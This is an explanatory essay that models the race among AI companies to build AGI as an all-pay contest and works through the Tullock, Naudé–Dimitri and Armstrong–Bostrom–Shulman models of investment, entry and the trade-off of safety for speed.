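# The race to artificial general intelligence as an all-pay contest, and whether it can be avoided

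## The AGI race as a contest in which losers also pay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work. An AGI race is a competition between companies or states to build it first. Some writers call this an arms race, though the competitors want a technology and its rewards and need not be stockpiling weapons. Economists can model such a race as an all-pay contest, in which entrants compete for a prize and even the losers bear their own costs. For example, a company that spends a hundred billion dollars on research and comes second does not get that money back.

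Few companies are racing to build AGI in late 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety audits in September, and these six are a fair list of the American competitors. Chinese developers are racing too, although Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as also pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The sums involved are very large. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a value of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which compares the two leading firms, puts their commitments to pay for computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750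 billion for OpenAI. Much of that computing power will serve paying customers, so these figures overstate what the two firms are staking on the race itself.

Companies spend so much to be first partly because one that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. Gan notes that people inside the industry raise this objection to slowing down. Another reason is that if AI speeds up AI research, a short lead in time can become a large lead in ability. Hashim and colleagues report a growing belief that the companies are close to AI that can train a more powerful successor by itself, by some accounts as early as the summer of 2027. In a scenario that Gan offers as an illustration, not a forecast, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field (a higher bar than AGI) in 18 months, with half of that progress coming in about the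 last three. A lab following the same path three months behind would be only halfway there when the leader finished.

A stronger claim is that the race is winner-takes-all, meaning the first to succeed gets the whole prize. The simplest contest models assume this.

### Players, payoffs and two small games

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choice affects the outcome, here a company or a state. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player gains by changing its choice alone. An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a player ignores when making a choice. Gan's example is the danger of fast development, where each lab counts only its own share of the risk that its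 speed adds for all of them.

Two labs, A and B, can each race or pace themselves. Pacing means developing more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. So A should race whatever B does, and the same goes for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, even though both would be better off if they both paced and got 3 each. This happens because of an externality. When A switches from pacing to racing against a pacing rival, A gains 1 but B loses 3.

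Now suppose that if either lab races, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that destroys both labs' payoffs. This halves the expected payoffs in every cell where at least one lab races.

| Assurance game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Racing is still the best response to a rival that races (0.5 against 0), but pacing is now the best response to a rival that paces (3 against 2). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both labs pace and a bad one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should pace if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The first game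 turns into the second when the risk of catastrophe rises above 25%, because racing alone is then worth less than the 3 that each lab gets when both pace.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same divide in a much richer model. When the risk is low relative to the profits from going further, a firm prefers to keep developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh think the second case may describe the real labs, and cite an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be "better for the world".

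This is weaker evidence than it looks. Pacing together beats racing together in both tables, so a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer as a lab in an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a lab would hold back once it knew that its rival had. Amodei went on to complain that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. That worry fits the first table, where promises without enforcement are worth nothing, though players in the second might also want enforcement, mostly as reassurance. Actions are more informative when a lab stands to lose by them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays press reports from the end of November that OpenAI joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace without committing to specific measures, and that Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. The delay is better evidence than the call, because Anthropic loses something if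 nobody follows.

### The all-pay auction

Pacing or racing is a yes-or-no choice, whereas contest models let each player choose *how much* effort to put in. In *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests*, Konrad (2009) explains that these models are distinctive because effort is sunk, meaning a player cannot recover it, win or lose. A player's payoff is therefore its chance of winning times the value it puts on the prize, minus its effort. The model also needs a contest success function, the formula that turns all the contestants' efforts into each one's chance of winning. In *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) singles out two prominent ones: the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain, and the Tullock contest, in which more effort raises the chance of winning but does not guarantee it.

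In the auction, lab A values the prize at 10 and lab B values it at 6 (the units could be billions of dollars), and both know this. The gap may reflect a difference in ability rather than in how much the labs want the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a lab that values the prize at 10 but pays 1.67 for each unit of effort will behave exactly like a lab that values it at 6 and pays 1.

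No predictable pair of bids is stable. Suppose A knew that B would bid 3. A would bid slightly more and win, and B would lose 3 and get nothing. B would then want either to outbid A slightly or to drop to zero. The two can keep outbidding each other up to 6, at which point B has no reason to go on and quits. But once B has quit, A has no reason to bid 6, because a bid of almost nothing would win. And if A bids almost nothing, B wants to come back in.

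The way out is for each lab to be unpredictable in just the right way, a so-called mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Baye and colleagues give the solution for two unequal values, which they credit to Hillman and Riley. With values of 10 and 6 it goes as follows:

- A picks its bid at random between 0 and 6, with every amount equally likely.
- B stays out 40% of the time, and otherwise also picks evenly between 0 and 6.

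Neither lab can do better by changing its strategy. If B bids x, where x is at most 6, its chance of beating A is x/6, so it expects 6 × (x/6) − x = 0, the same as if it stayed out. If A bids x, its chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.6 × (x/6) = (4 + x)/10, so it expects 10 × (4 + x)/10 − x = 4 for any x up to 6. Neither lab gains by bidding more than 6, because a bid of 6 already wins for certain against the other's strategy.

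So A expects to gain 4, the gap between the two values, and B expects to gain nothing, although it wins three times out of ten. A's average bid is 3. B's is 1.8, because it takes part only 60% of the time. Expected total effort is 4.8.

Now let B value the prize at 10 as well. Neither lab ever stays out. Each picks a bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 10 equally likely, and so spends 5 on average. Expected total spending equals the value of the prize, and both labs expect to gain zero. In half of all cases, the two labs together spend more than the prize is worth to either. Adding a third or fourth lab with the same value does not change the expected total. Baye and colleagues prove that there are then infinitely many equilibria, which differ in who bids how much, but expected spending equals the value of the prize in all of them. Spending in this model rises when the strongest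 contestants are more closely matched. Raising B's value for the prize from 6 to 10 more than doubles the expected total.

*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2009) extends the analysis to players who differ in more complicated ways, with R&D races among the intended applications. It defines a player's reach as the highest effort at which winning would still be worth it. Here A's reach is 10 and B's is 6. With one prize, outside some knife-edge cases, each player's expected payoff is what it would earn by winning with effort equal to the second-highest reach, or zero if that would be a loss. So the number of players who expect to gain anything equals the number of prizes, which is one in a winner-takes-all race.

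An AI lab that loses the race doesn't lose everything it invested, since it still owns data centers and can sell computing power to customers. Siegel shows that expected payoffs do not depend on how much a player pays when it loses, so long as it pays something. If the labs with values 10 and 6 got back half of every losing bid, A would still expect 4 and B would still expect nothing, because both would bid more aggressively. Another result is that a large enough head start can prevent a race, even when the prize is valuable. If one firm can reach, for free, a level that would cost any rival at least the whole prize to match, there is an equilibrium in which that firm wins and nobody invests anything.

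### The Tullock contest

In the auction, a lab that outspends its rival by one dollar is certain to win, but in research a smaller team sometimes has the better idea. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a contest that works like a raffle, in which each player's chance of winning is its share of total effort. If A puts in 6 units of effort and B puts in 4, A wins 60% of the time.

Since a bit more effort now buys only a bit more chance, the labs can settle on steady, predictable amounts. Say there are n identical labs that each value the prize at V. Write x for one lab's effort and X for the total. The lab's payoff is V × x/X − x. One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², which is worth V(X − x)/X² to the lab, and it costs 1. The lab should keep adding effort until the gain has fallen to the cost:

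V(X − x)/X² = 1

Identical labs choose the same effort, so X = nx and X − x = (n − 1)x. Putting these in gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V/n²

If the prize is worth 10, two labs put in 2.5 each, for a total of 5. Four labs put in 1.875 each, for a total of 7.5, and ten put in 0.9 each, for a total of 9. As the number of labs grows, each puts in less, but the total approaches the full value of the prize. Each lab's expected gain falls from 2.5 with two labs to 0.625 with four and 0.1 with ten.

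In this contest, a lab's best response first rises and then falls as its rival puts in more effort. For two labs with a prize of 10, the best response to a rival's effort y is √(10y) − y. This is 0.9 when the rival puts in 0.1, peaks at 2.5 when the rival also puts in 2.5, and falls to zero when the rival puts in 10. Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, notes that this rules out some standard methods for predicting how such games respond to change, because those methods need best responses that only rise or only fall.

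If the same two labs, with values 10 and 6, compete in a Tullock contest, A puts in about 2.3 and B about 1.4. The total is 3.75, compared with 4.8 in the auction. B wins 37.5% of the time and expects a gain of about 0.8, so the weaker lab does better than in the auction because luck plays a part.

### Decisiveness, dissipation and giving up

The two contests lie on a scale of decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small advantage in effort or capability raises the chance of winning. Raising each effort to a power r before calculating the shares adds decisiveness to Tullock's formula. At r = 0, effort makes no difference and the winner is random. At r = 1, the contest is the raffle just described. Baye and colleagues observe that the contest becomes the all-pay auction as r grows without limit. The table shows how r affects two equal labs competing for a prize of 10.

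| Power r | Chance of winning with effort 6 against 4 | Total effort in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 60% | 5 |
| 2 | 69% | 10 |
| no limit (auction) | 100% | 10 on average |

Effort grows in proportion to r up to r = 2, where the two labs together spend as much as the prize is worth. Above that, each lab would spend more than it expects to win under the formula, so the labs cannot settle on fixed levels of effort and must randomize, much as they do in the auction.

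How decisive is the AGI race? As far as I can tell from Gan's work nobody has a measurement.

To set the sensitivity of the contest in its model, Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research and works out what value would make that worthwhile. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in a model, but it does not show whether the real race is close to a raffle or close to an auction.

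Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that contestants spend competing for it. It is 50% for two equal labs in the raffle, 75% for four, and 100% in the auction. Tullock was originally interested in monopolies, and argued in a 1967 paper that firms spend most of a monopoly's profits fighting to obtain it. *An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who faced 600 lawsuits over the telephone patent. But dissipation is not always waste. Corchón distinguishes fights over an existing privilege, which a planner concerned with welfare would stop, from contests whose efforts produce something useful, such as R&D, which the same planner might subsidize. Spending on AI research clearly produces useful things, but whether it is worth subsidizing depends on its dangers, which the basic contest model leaves out.

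Weak contestants often give up. In the raffle, a lab's first small unit of effort gives it a chance of winning of about 1/X, where X is its rivals' total effort, so entering is worthwhile only if the lab values the prize at more than X. Two labs that each value the prize at 10 spend a total of 5, so a third will join only if it values the prize at more than 5. Three such labs spend 6.67, so a fourth must value the prize at more than that. Corchón proves the general version. The auction is harsher on weak labs. If the three strongest labs all value the prize differently, the third-strongest never bids.

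Falling behind during a race can have the same effect. Konrad calls this the discouragement effect. In a race for a prize of 10, where each breakthrough is a separate raffle, the leader might need one more breakthrough and the follower two. If the follower wins the next round, the labs are level, and a level contest is worth 2.5 to each. The follower therefore gains 2.5 by winning the round, while the leader gains 7.5, because it gets 10 if it wins and 2.5 if it loses. The leader will put in three times as much effort and win the round three times out of four. If each round is an auction instead, drawing level is worth nothing, because the labs' combined effort would then use up the whole value of the prize. The follower therefore makes no effort.

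Contest models predict the heaviest spending when competitors are level, and Parekh calls Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck". The models are less good at explaining why companies further back keep spending. One possible reason is that AI companies sell each AI model along the way, and Konrad notes that effort need not collapse when players win something from each round.

Economists developed much of this theory to study patent races. In the models of Loury in 1979, and of Lee and Wilde and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980, each firm chose once how much to invest. Later work in the 1980s let firms watch their rivals' progress and respond to it, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. In the 2010s, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the approach to AI by modeling teams that give up safety for speed, and Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri then treated the AGI race explicitly as an all-pay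 contest. More models followed in 2025 and 2026, including those of Fudenberg and Koh and of Gan, which add the possibility, absent from the patent races, of a disaster that ruins every competitor at once. "Effort" can then mean either money spent, as in a patent race, or safety given up, and the same formulas can describe both. But unlike overspending on research, which loses the lab's own investors' money, skimping on safety puts everyone else at risk too.

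## Which teams enter the race: the Naudé–Dimitri model

Earlier work on AI races took the number of teams as fixed. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) asked which teams would choose to enter and what governments could do about it. They conclude that in a winner-takes-all race only the most competitive team invests anything, unless several tie for first place. This differs sharply from the standard contests of the previous section, where a lab that valued the prize at 6 still competed against one that valued it at 10, although in the auction it did so only some of the time.

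Two teams each choose once how much to invest, and the prize is worth 1 to the team that wins it. Naudé and Dimitri picture the prize as an AI that dominates all earlier applications and gives its owner a definitive advantage over the other team. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team's chance of winning is

p = a × x/(b + x + y)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the best chance a team could have with its technology and know-how, however much it spent. The number b measures how difficult the research is for that team. A team with no rival that invests b gets half of its best possible chance, so a larger b means the team must spend more for the same chance. With a = 1 and b = 0, the model is the Tullock raffle, and somebody always wins. Otherwise both teams can fail, which seems right for a technology that nobody has built yet.

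Each unit of investment costs c, measured in the same units as the prize, so the team's expected profit is p − c × x. The two teams below, whose numbers are invented, serve as an example throughout.

| | Best chance a | Unit cost c | Difficulty b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team 1** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Team 2** | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Team 1 has somewhat better prospects and does research more cheaply.

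Each team in the Naudé–Dimitri model maximizes its chance of winning, provided it doesn't expect to lose money, whereas players in a standard contest maximize expected profit. An example would be a lab whose founders want to build AGI first and whose investors will fund anything that breaks even on average.

### The competition coefficient

More investment always raises a team's chance of winning, so a team of this kind keeps investing until one more unit would put it in the red. It expects at least to break even when

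a × x/(b + x + y) ≥ c × x

Dividing both sides by x and rearranging gives b + x + y ≤ a/c, or

x ≤ (a/c − b) − y

So the team's best response is to invest a/c − b − y if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. Naudé and Dimitri call a/c − b the team's competition coefficient, which is the total investment by both teams at which this team just breaks even. Team 1's coefficient is 0.4/0.4 − 0.2 = 0.8, and team 2's is 0.35/0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5.

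A team always cuts its effort by one unit for each unit a rival adds. In the raffle with profit-seeking labs, by contrast, a lab at first responds to a rival's effort by increasing its own.

### Why only one team invests

If both teams invest, each must be at its own break-even point, so total investment would have to equal both 0.8 (for team 1) and 0.5 (for team 2), which is impossible. If only team 2 invests, it puts in 0.5, but team 1 can invest without a loss until the total reaches 0.8, so it adds 0.3 and team 2 loses money. The teams can't both stay out either, because either one would gain by entering alone.

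The only possibility left is that team 1 invests 0.8 and team 2 invests nothing. Team 2 would lose money by investing, because its first small investment would earn 0.35/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.35 per unit and cost 0.5 per unit. This is Naudé and Dimitri's Proposition 1: the team with the higher coefficient invests an amount equal to that coefficient, and its rival stays out. If neither coefficient is positive, neither team invests.

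Team 1 squeezes team 2 out step by step. Team 2 starts alone at 0.5. Team 1 enters at 0.3, so team 2 cuts back to 0.2. Team 1 then expands to 0.6, which is more than team 2's coefficient, so team 2 quits and team 1 goes to 0.8.

The argument works for any number of teams. Two teams can both be active only if they break even at the same total, which requires equal coefficients. So only the teams tied for the highest coefficient can invest. Their total investment equals that coefficient, but they can divide it in any way. If ten teams tie, any number of them from one to ten can be active in equilibrium, and the model doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur.

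A team can have a high coefficient without having a high chance of success. If team 2's unit cost fell from 0.5 to 0.3, its coefficient would rise to about 0.97, and it would push team 1 out of the race. The chance that anyone builds AGI would then be 0.29, lower than the 0.32 when team 1 is the one investing.

### An empty track and no profit

When team 1 invests 0.8, its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.32. Its costs are also 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so its expected profit is zero. It has a 32% chance of gaining 0.68 and a 68% chance of losing 0.32. If AGI were worth $1 trillion to its owner, team 1 would spend $320 billion for a 32% chance of getting it.

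In the standard contests, competition uses up the value of the prize. In this model, the leading team spends its whole expected prize even with no active competitor, because it keeps investing long after the extra chance of success has stopped being worth the cost. At an investment of 0.8, further investment costs 0.4 per unit but raises team 1's chance of success at a rate of only 0.08 per unit, so the last dollar spent adds 20 cents to its expected prize.

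So team 1 would still invest 0.8, with the same chance of success, if team 2 did not exist. This is odd for a model of a race, since no team speeds up because of a rival. It also means a government could remove every team except the strongest without changing anything. If it removed the strongest team instead, team 2 would enter and invest 0.5, and the chance of AGI would fall to 0.25.

### When the stronger team wants profit

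Naudé and Dimitri next let team 1 maximize expected profit while team 2 goes on maximizing its chance of winning. Team 1 now stops when the gain from a little more investment has fallen to its cost:

a(b + y)/(b + x + y)² = c

For team 1, a/c is 1, so this becomes (0.2 + x + y)² = 0.2 + y. If team 2 stayed out, team 1 would invest only about 0.25. But team 2 can invest without a loss until total investment reaches 0.5, so it now enters and brings the total up to that level. Putting this total into team 1's condition gives 0.7² = 0.2 + y, so team 2 invests 0.29 and team 1 invests 0.21.

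Team 1's chance of success is then 0.12 and team 2's is 0.145. The weaker team is now the more likely winner, but team 1 accepts this because its expected profit has risen from zero to 0.036. Although the race has twice as many teams, the total chance of AGI has fallen from 0.32 to 0.265.

This is an example of Proposition 2, which gives the conditions under which both teams take part. Naudé and Dimitri explain that a profit-seeking leader invests less and so does not discourage the weaker team. (In an earlier passage, they write that a leader who cares about the chance of success attracts more competitors. That has the effect the wrong way round.)

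Naudé and Dimitri do not work out the case where both teams maximize profit, as in a standard contest, but it follows from their formula. The table shows it alongside the other combinations.

| Who maximizes profit | Team 1 invests | Team 2 invests | Chance of AGI | Expected profit (team 1, team 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0 | 0.32 | 0, 0 |
| Team 2 only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.32 | 0, 0 |
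| Team 1 only | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.265 | 0.036, 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 0.078, 0.014 |

Team 2's motives don't affect how many teams enter. Only one team invests if team 1, the leader, is willing to spend all of its expected winnings to win, but both enter if team 1 wants profit.

Whatever its own goal, a team enters when its rivals' total investment is below its coefficient, but the leader's goal changes how much the leader spends. A leader that spends 0.8 keeps out a rival with a coefficient of 0.79, which is almost its equal. A profit-seeking leader would spend about 0.25, so it would keep out only rivals with less than a third of its own coefficient. The finding that weak teams stay out is therefore fairly robust and matches the standard theory, but the finding that *all but the best* stay out is not robust, because it depends on the leader's goal.

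Naudé and Dimitri list several motives for racing, including the advantage of being first and the money to be made from making labor more productive, since about two-thirds of GDP in advanced economies goes to workers. They also mention a nearly religious belief in technology as humanity's savior, which best fits a team that wants to win for its own sake, like team 1 in the first row. AI labs' huge spending ahead of any profit looks like the behavior of such a team, but a patient company that expects large profits later would also spend that way. A company with public shareholders, as Anthropic now is, will probably find it hard to explain why it keeps making investments that return 20 cents on the dollar.

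The model also assumes that the teams know all the coefficients, but no team knows its best possible chance of building something that has never existed. Suppose team 2 wrongly believes that its a is 0.55 rather than 0.35, and team 1 knows how much team 2 plans to spend. Team 2 thinks its coefficient is 0.9, invests that much, and drives team 1 out. Its true chance of success is 0.29 and its costs are 0.45, so it should expect to lose 0.16. If teams can be wrong about themselves, the one that enters may be the most optimistic rather than the most competitive.

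### The intermediate prize

Up to this point a team that fails to build AGI has nothing to show for it. Naudé and Dimitri relax this by adding an intermediate prize for an advanced AI that falls short of dominance. It is worth some amount α between 0 and 1. A team's chance of getting only this prize is d × x/(b + x + y), the same formula as before with a different ceiling. The team's expected winnings are then

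(a + α × d) × x/(b + x + y)

This is the original problem with a + αd in place of a, so all the earlier results carry over with a higher coefficient.

Suppose the intermediate prize is worth 0.4, team 1's ceiling d is 0.5, and both teams again maximize their chances subject to breaking even. Then a + αd is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, and team 1's coefficient rises from 0.8 to 0.6/0.4 − 0.2 = 1.3, so it invests 1.3. Its chance of AGI is 0.4 × 1.3/1.5, or about 35%, and its chance of the intermediate prize is about 43%. The chance that it gets nothing falls from 68% to 22%.

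Naudé and Dimitri give a different formula for the chance of AGI in this case, a + αd − bc, which here comes to 0.52. This must be a mistake, because team 1's chance can never exceed its ceiling of 0.4. The formula actually gives the expected value of the two prizes together. After this correction, a consolation prize still makes AGI more likely, as they conclude.

The effect is small in this example because team 1 was already close to its ceiling. It invests over 60% more but gains less than three percentage points. An intermediate prize matters much more if nobody would otherwise enter, because it can start a race to AGI that the value of AGI alone would not. If the difficulty b were 1.1 for both teams, both coefficients would be negative and there would be no race. With the prize, team 1's coefficient would be 0.4, so it would enter and have an 11% chance of building AGI.

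The intermediate prize does not bring in the runner-up. Even if team 2 had the highest d the model allows it, 0.65, its coefficient would be 1.02, below team 1's 1.3. Under Naudé and Dimitri's own results, the number of entrants stays at one, except in ties and cases where nobody would have entered without the prize. They nonetheless suggest at one point that an intermediate prize attracts more competitors, and at another that it could reduce the number able to take part.

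Naudé and Dimitri recommend that governments use public procurement to create intermediate prizes, alongside taxes on AI. They argue that the extra investment will improve the quality of the research, and so of the AGI. But the model has no measure of quality. Investment raises the chance of getting a prize equally for a friendly AGI and a disastrous one. If team 1 is heading for a dangerous AGI, the intermediate prize makes that outcome more likely. Naudé and Dimitri partly accept this, writing that the higher chance of AGI makes public control more urgent. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) still present the intermediate prize and the teams' goals as the crucial insight, and still aim at a better-quality AGI.

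### From one team to half a dozen

Naudé and Dimitri conclude from Proposition 1 that the number of teams competing for AGI will probably never be very large, given how difficult AGI is. They estimate that there were about half a dozen serious contenders in 2018.

This forecast does not really follow from the model, which predicts one team. Raising the difficulty b by the same amount for every team doesn't support the forecast either, because all the coefficients fall together and the same team stays on top until nobody enters. The intuition that harder research means fewer teams works better when the teams want profit. In the example with two profit-seeking teams, both enter if b is below 0.49, only team 1 enters if b is between 0.49 and 1, and neither enters if b is above 1. So the forecast has more support in the standard contest than in the one Naudé and Dimitri chose.

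The model has still done well as a forecast. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, describes the frontier as a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Parekh counts only two front-runners, Anthropic and OpenAI, with annualized revenues of $81 billion and about $70 billion. A looser definition could add other companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), including Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. The index rates nine companies in all, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), but not all of them are serious contenders to build AGI first. A reasonable middle estimate is about six teams.

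Naudé and Dimitri were less successful at identifying the teams. Their evidence was that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated US patent applications in machine learning, though they acknowledged that this left out Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba. Of the three, only Google is on Benaich's list eight years later, and Anthropic did not yet exist in 2018. Patent counts were evidently a poor guide to which teams had the highest coefficients, or else the coefficients changed a great deal, which a model where each team chooses only once cannot capture.

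In the model, tied teams can all invest, but only if the tie is exact. If their coefficients differ by even 0.01, the weaker team invests nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI are level on model ability in Parekh's scoreboard, but it seems far-fetched that three companies with different costs, technologies and sources of money all break even at precisely the same total. More likely, the leaders are not spending everything they expect to win, or the others have reasons to stay that the formula leaves out. The most obvious reason is sales. In the model, a team's chance of winning the intermediate prize shrinks as its rival invests more, whereas a real runner-up can often keep selling to its own customers after the leader has outspent it.

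### Safety is not in the model

In *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*, a column for general readers, Naudé and Dimitri call the small number of teams "a positive conclusion" because AGI becomes harder to control as more teams compete. This reason does not come from their model, in which a team chooses only how much to invest. A team cannot choose to be careful, and the worst outcome for it is losing its money.

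The claim comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which lets teams trade safety for speed but takes the number of teams as given. In its model, extra teams make a disaster more likely if the teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, or if they know everybody's. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make a disaster *less* likely. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. So even in the model that Naudé and Dimitri borrow from, fewer teams are usually but not always safer.

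Combining the two models also implies that the danger from racing should disappear when only one team invests, because that team has nobody to outrun and no competitive reason to cut corners. This is the situation in Proposition 1, Naudé and Dimitri's main result, where there is hardly a race. But they do not believe the danger disappears, and they wrote the paper because they think an AGI race could threaten humanity's existence.

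It also matters which teams stay out. The three labs on Benaich's list, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have the highest safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, at 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of 4, though even Anthropic's is only a C+. If every other team dropped out today, the teams with the best safety grades would remain.

Nothing in the model ensures that things would stay that way. Safety work could easily enter the formula only through the unit cost c, where it puts the team that does it at a disadvantage. Take two copies of team 1, and let one of them save a tenth of its unit cost by skipping safety work. Its c falls from 0.4 to 0.36, and its coefficient rises from 0.8 to 0.91. When the leader spends all it can cover, the careful team invests nothing, and the careless one is the only team left in the race, with a 33% chance of building AGI. If safety work also made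 a project more likely to succeed, a would rise along with c, and the careful team might come out ahead. If both teams instead wanted profit, the careful one would invest less than its rival but stay in the race.

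## Why racing teams cut safety: leads, hostility and information

Teams in the Naudé–Dimitri model choose only how much to spend, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues their resources are fixed and they choose only how careful to be. Each team's capability reflects its talent, money and know-how, and being careful slows the team down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trade-off in today's market, where a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor.

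Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the top score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' safety levels don't affect that chance, because only the winner builds an AI.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning safely. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has a high e even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

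### How a lead makes safety affordable

Suppose team A leads team B by 0.2 in capability, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both were completely safe, A would win, and the payoffs would be 1 for A and 0.5 for B. But B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8. A would then cut its safety slightly to retake the lead, B would cut a little more, and so on.

The cutting stops when B no longer gains by overtaking. If A's safety is s, B must go just below s − 0.2 to win, and its payoff is then about s − 0.2. If B lets A win, it gets (1 − e) × s. So B overtakes only if

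s − lead > (1 − e) × s

which rearranges to s > lead/e. A can be as safe as lead/e without tempting B to overtake, but no safer. Since safety can't exceed 1,

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and lead/e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, A's safety is 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, A's safety falls to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At enmity of 0.2 or below, A can be completely safe.

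A still wins, as it would have if neither team had cut corners. At enmity 0.5, the race's only effect is to raise the chance of disaster from zero to 60%, which cuts A's payoff from 1 to 0.4 and B's from 0.5 to 0.2. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both teams end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Doubling the lead helps safety as much as halving the enmity between teams. Giving the losers a stake in the winner's success can lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits would have this effect.

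Low enmity is less reassuring if a rival is careless for its own reasons, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose B always picks a safety level of 0.4, and A doesn't mind B winning at all. If A is completely safe, B wins and there is a 60% chance of disaster. A can win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.6, which cuts the risk to about 40%, so A has a reason to be less than completely safe. This is the argument that "if we don't build it, someone worse will". In the model, it is correct for a leader that has judged its rival correctly, but never for B, because a team that is behind can win only by being less safe than the leader.

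### Three levels of knowledge

Teams in a real race may not know who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and compare three settings.

In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth e × s to it. But it wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

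s = µ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

In the second setting, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the most risk, because cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins, and a weak team rarely wins. With two teams and enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability, up to a maximum of 1.

In the third, everyone knows everything, and the lead determines the winner's safety as above.

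Armstrong and colleagues plot the results as curves for two and five teams. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1, enmity 1** | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **µ = 2, enmity 1** | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **µ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
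| | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A higher µ makes every setting safer, because cutting corners matters less when teams differ more in ability. Five teams are more dangerous than two throughout the table. When all teams know each other's capabilities, this is because the average lead shrinks from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. When each team knows only its own capability, five teams can be safer than two if µ is large. For example, at µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

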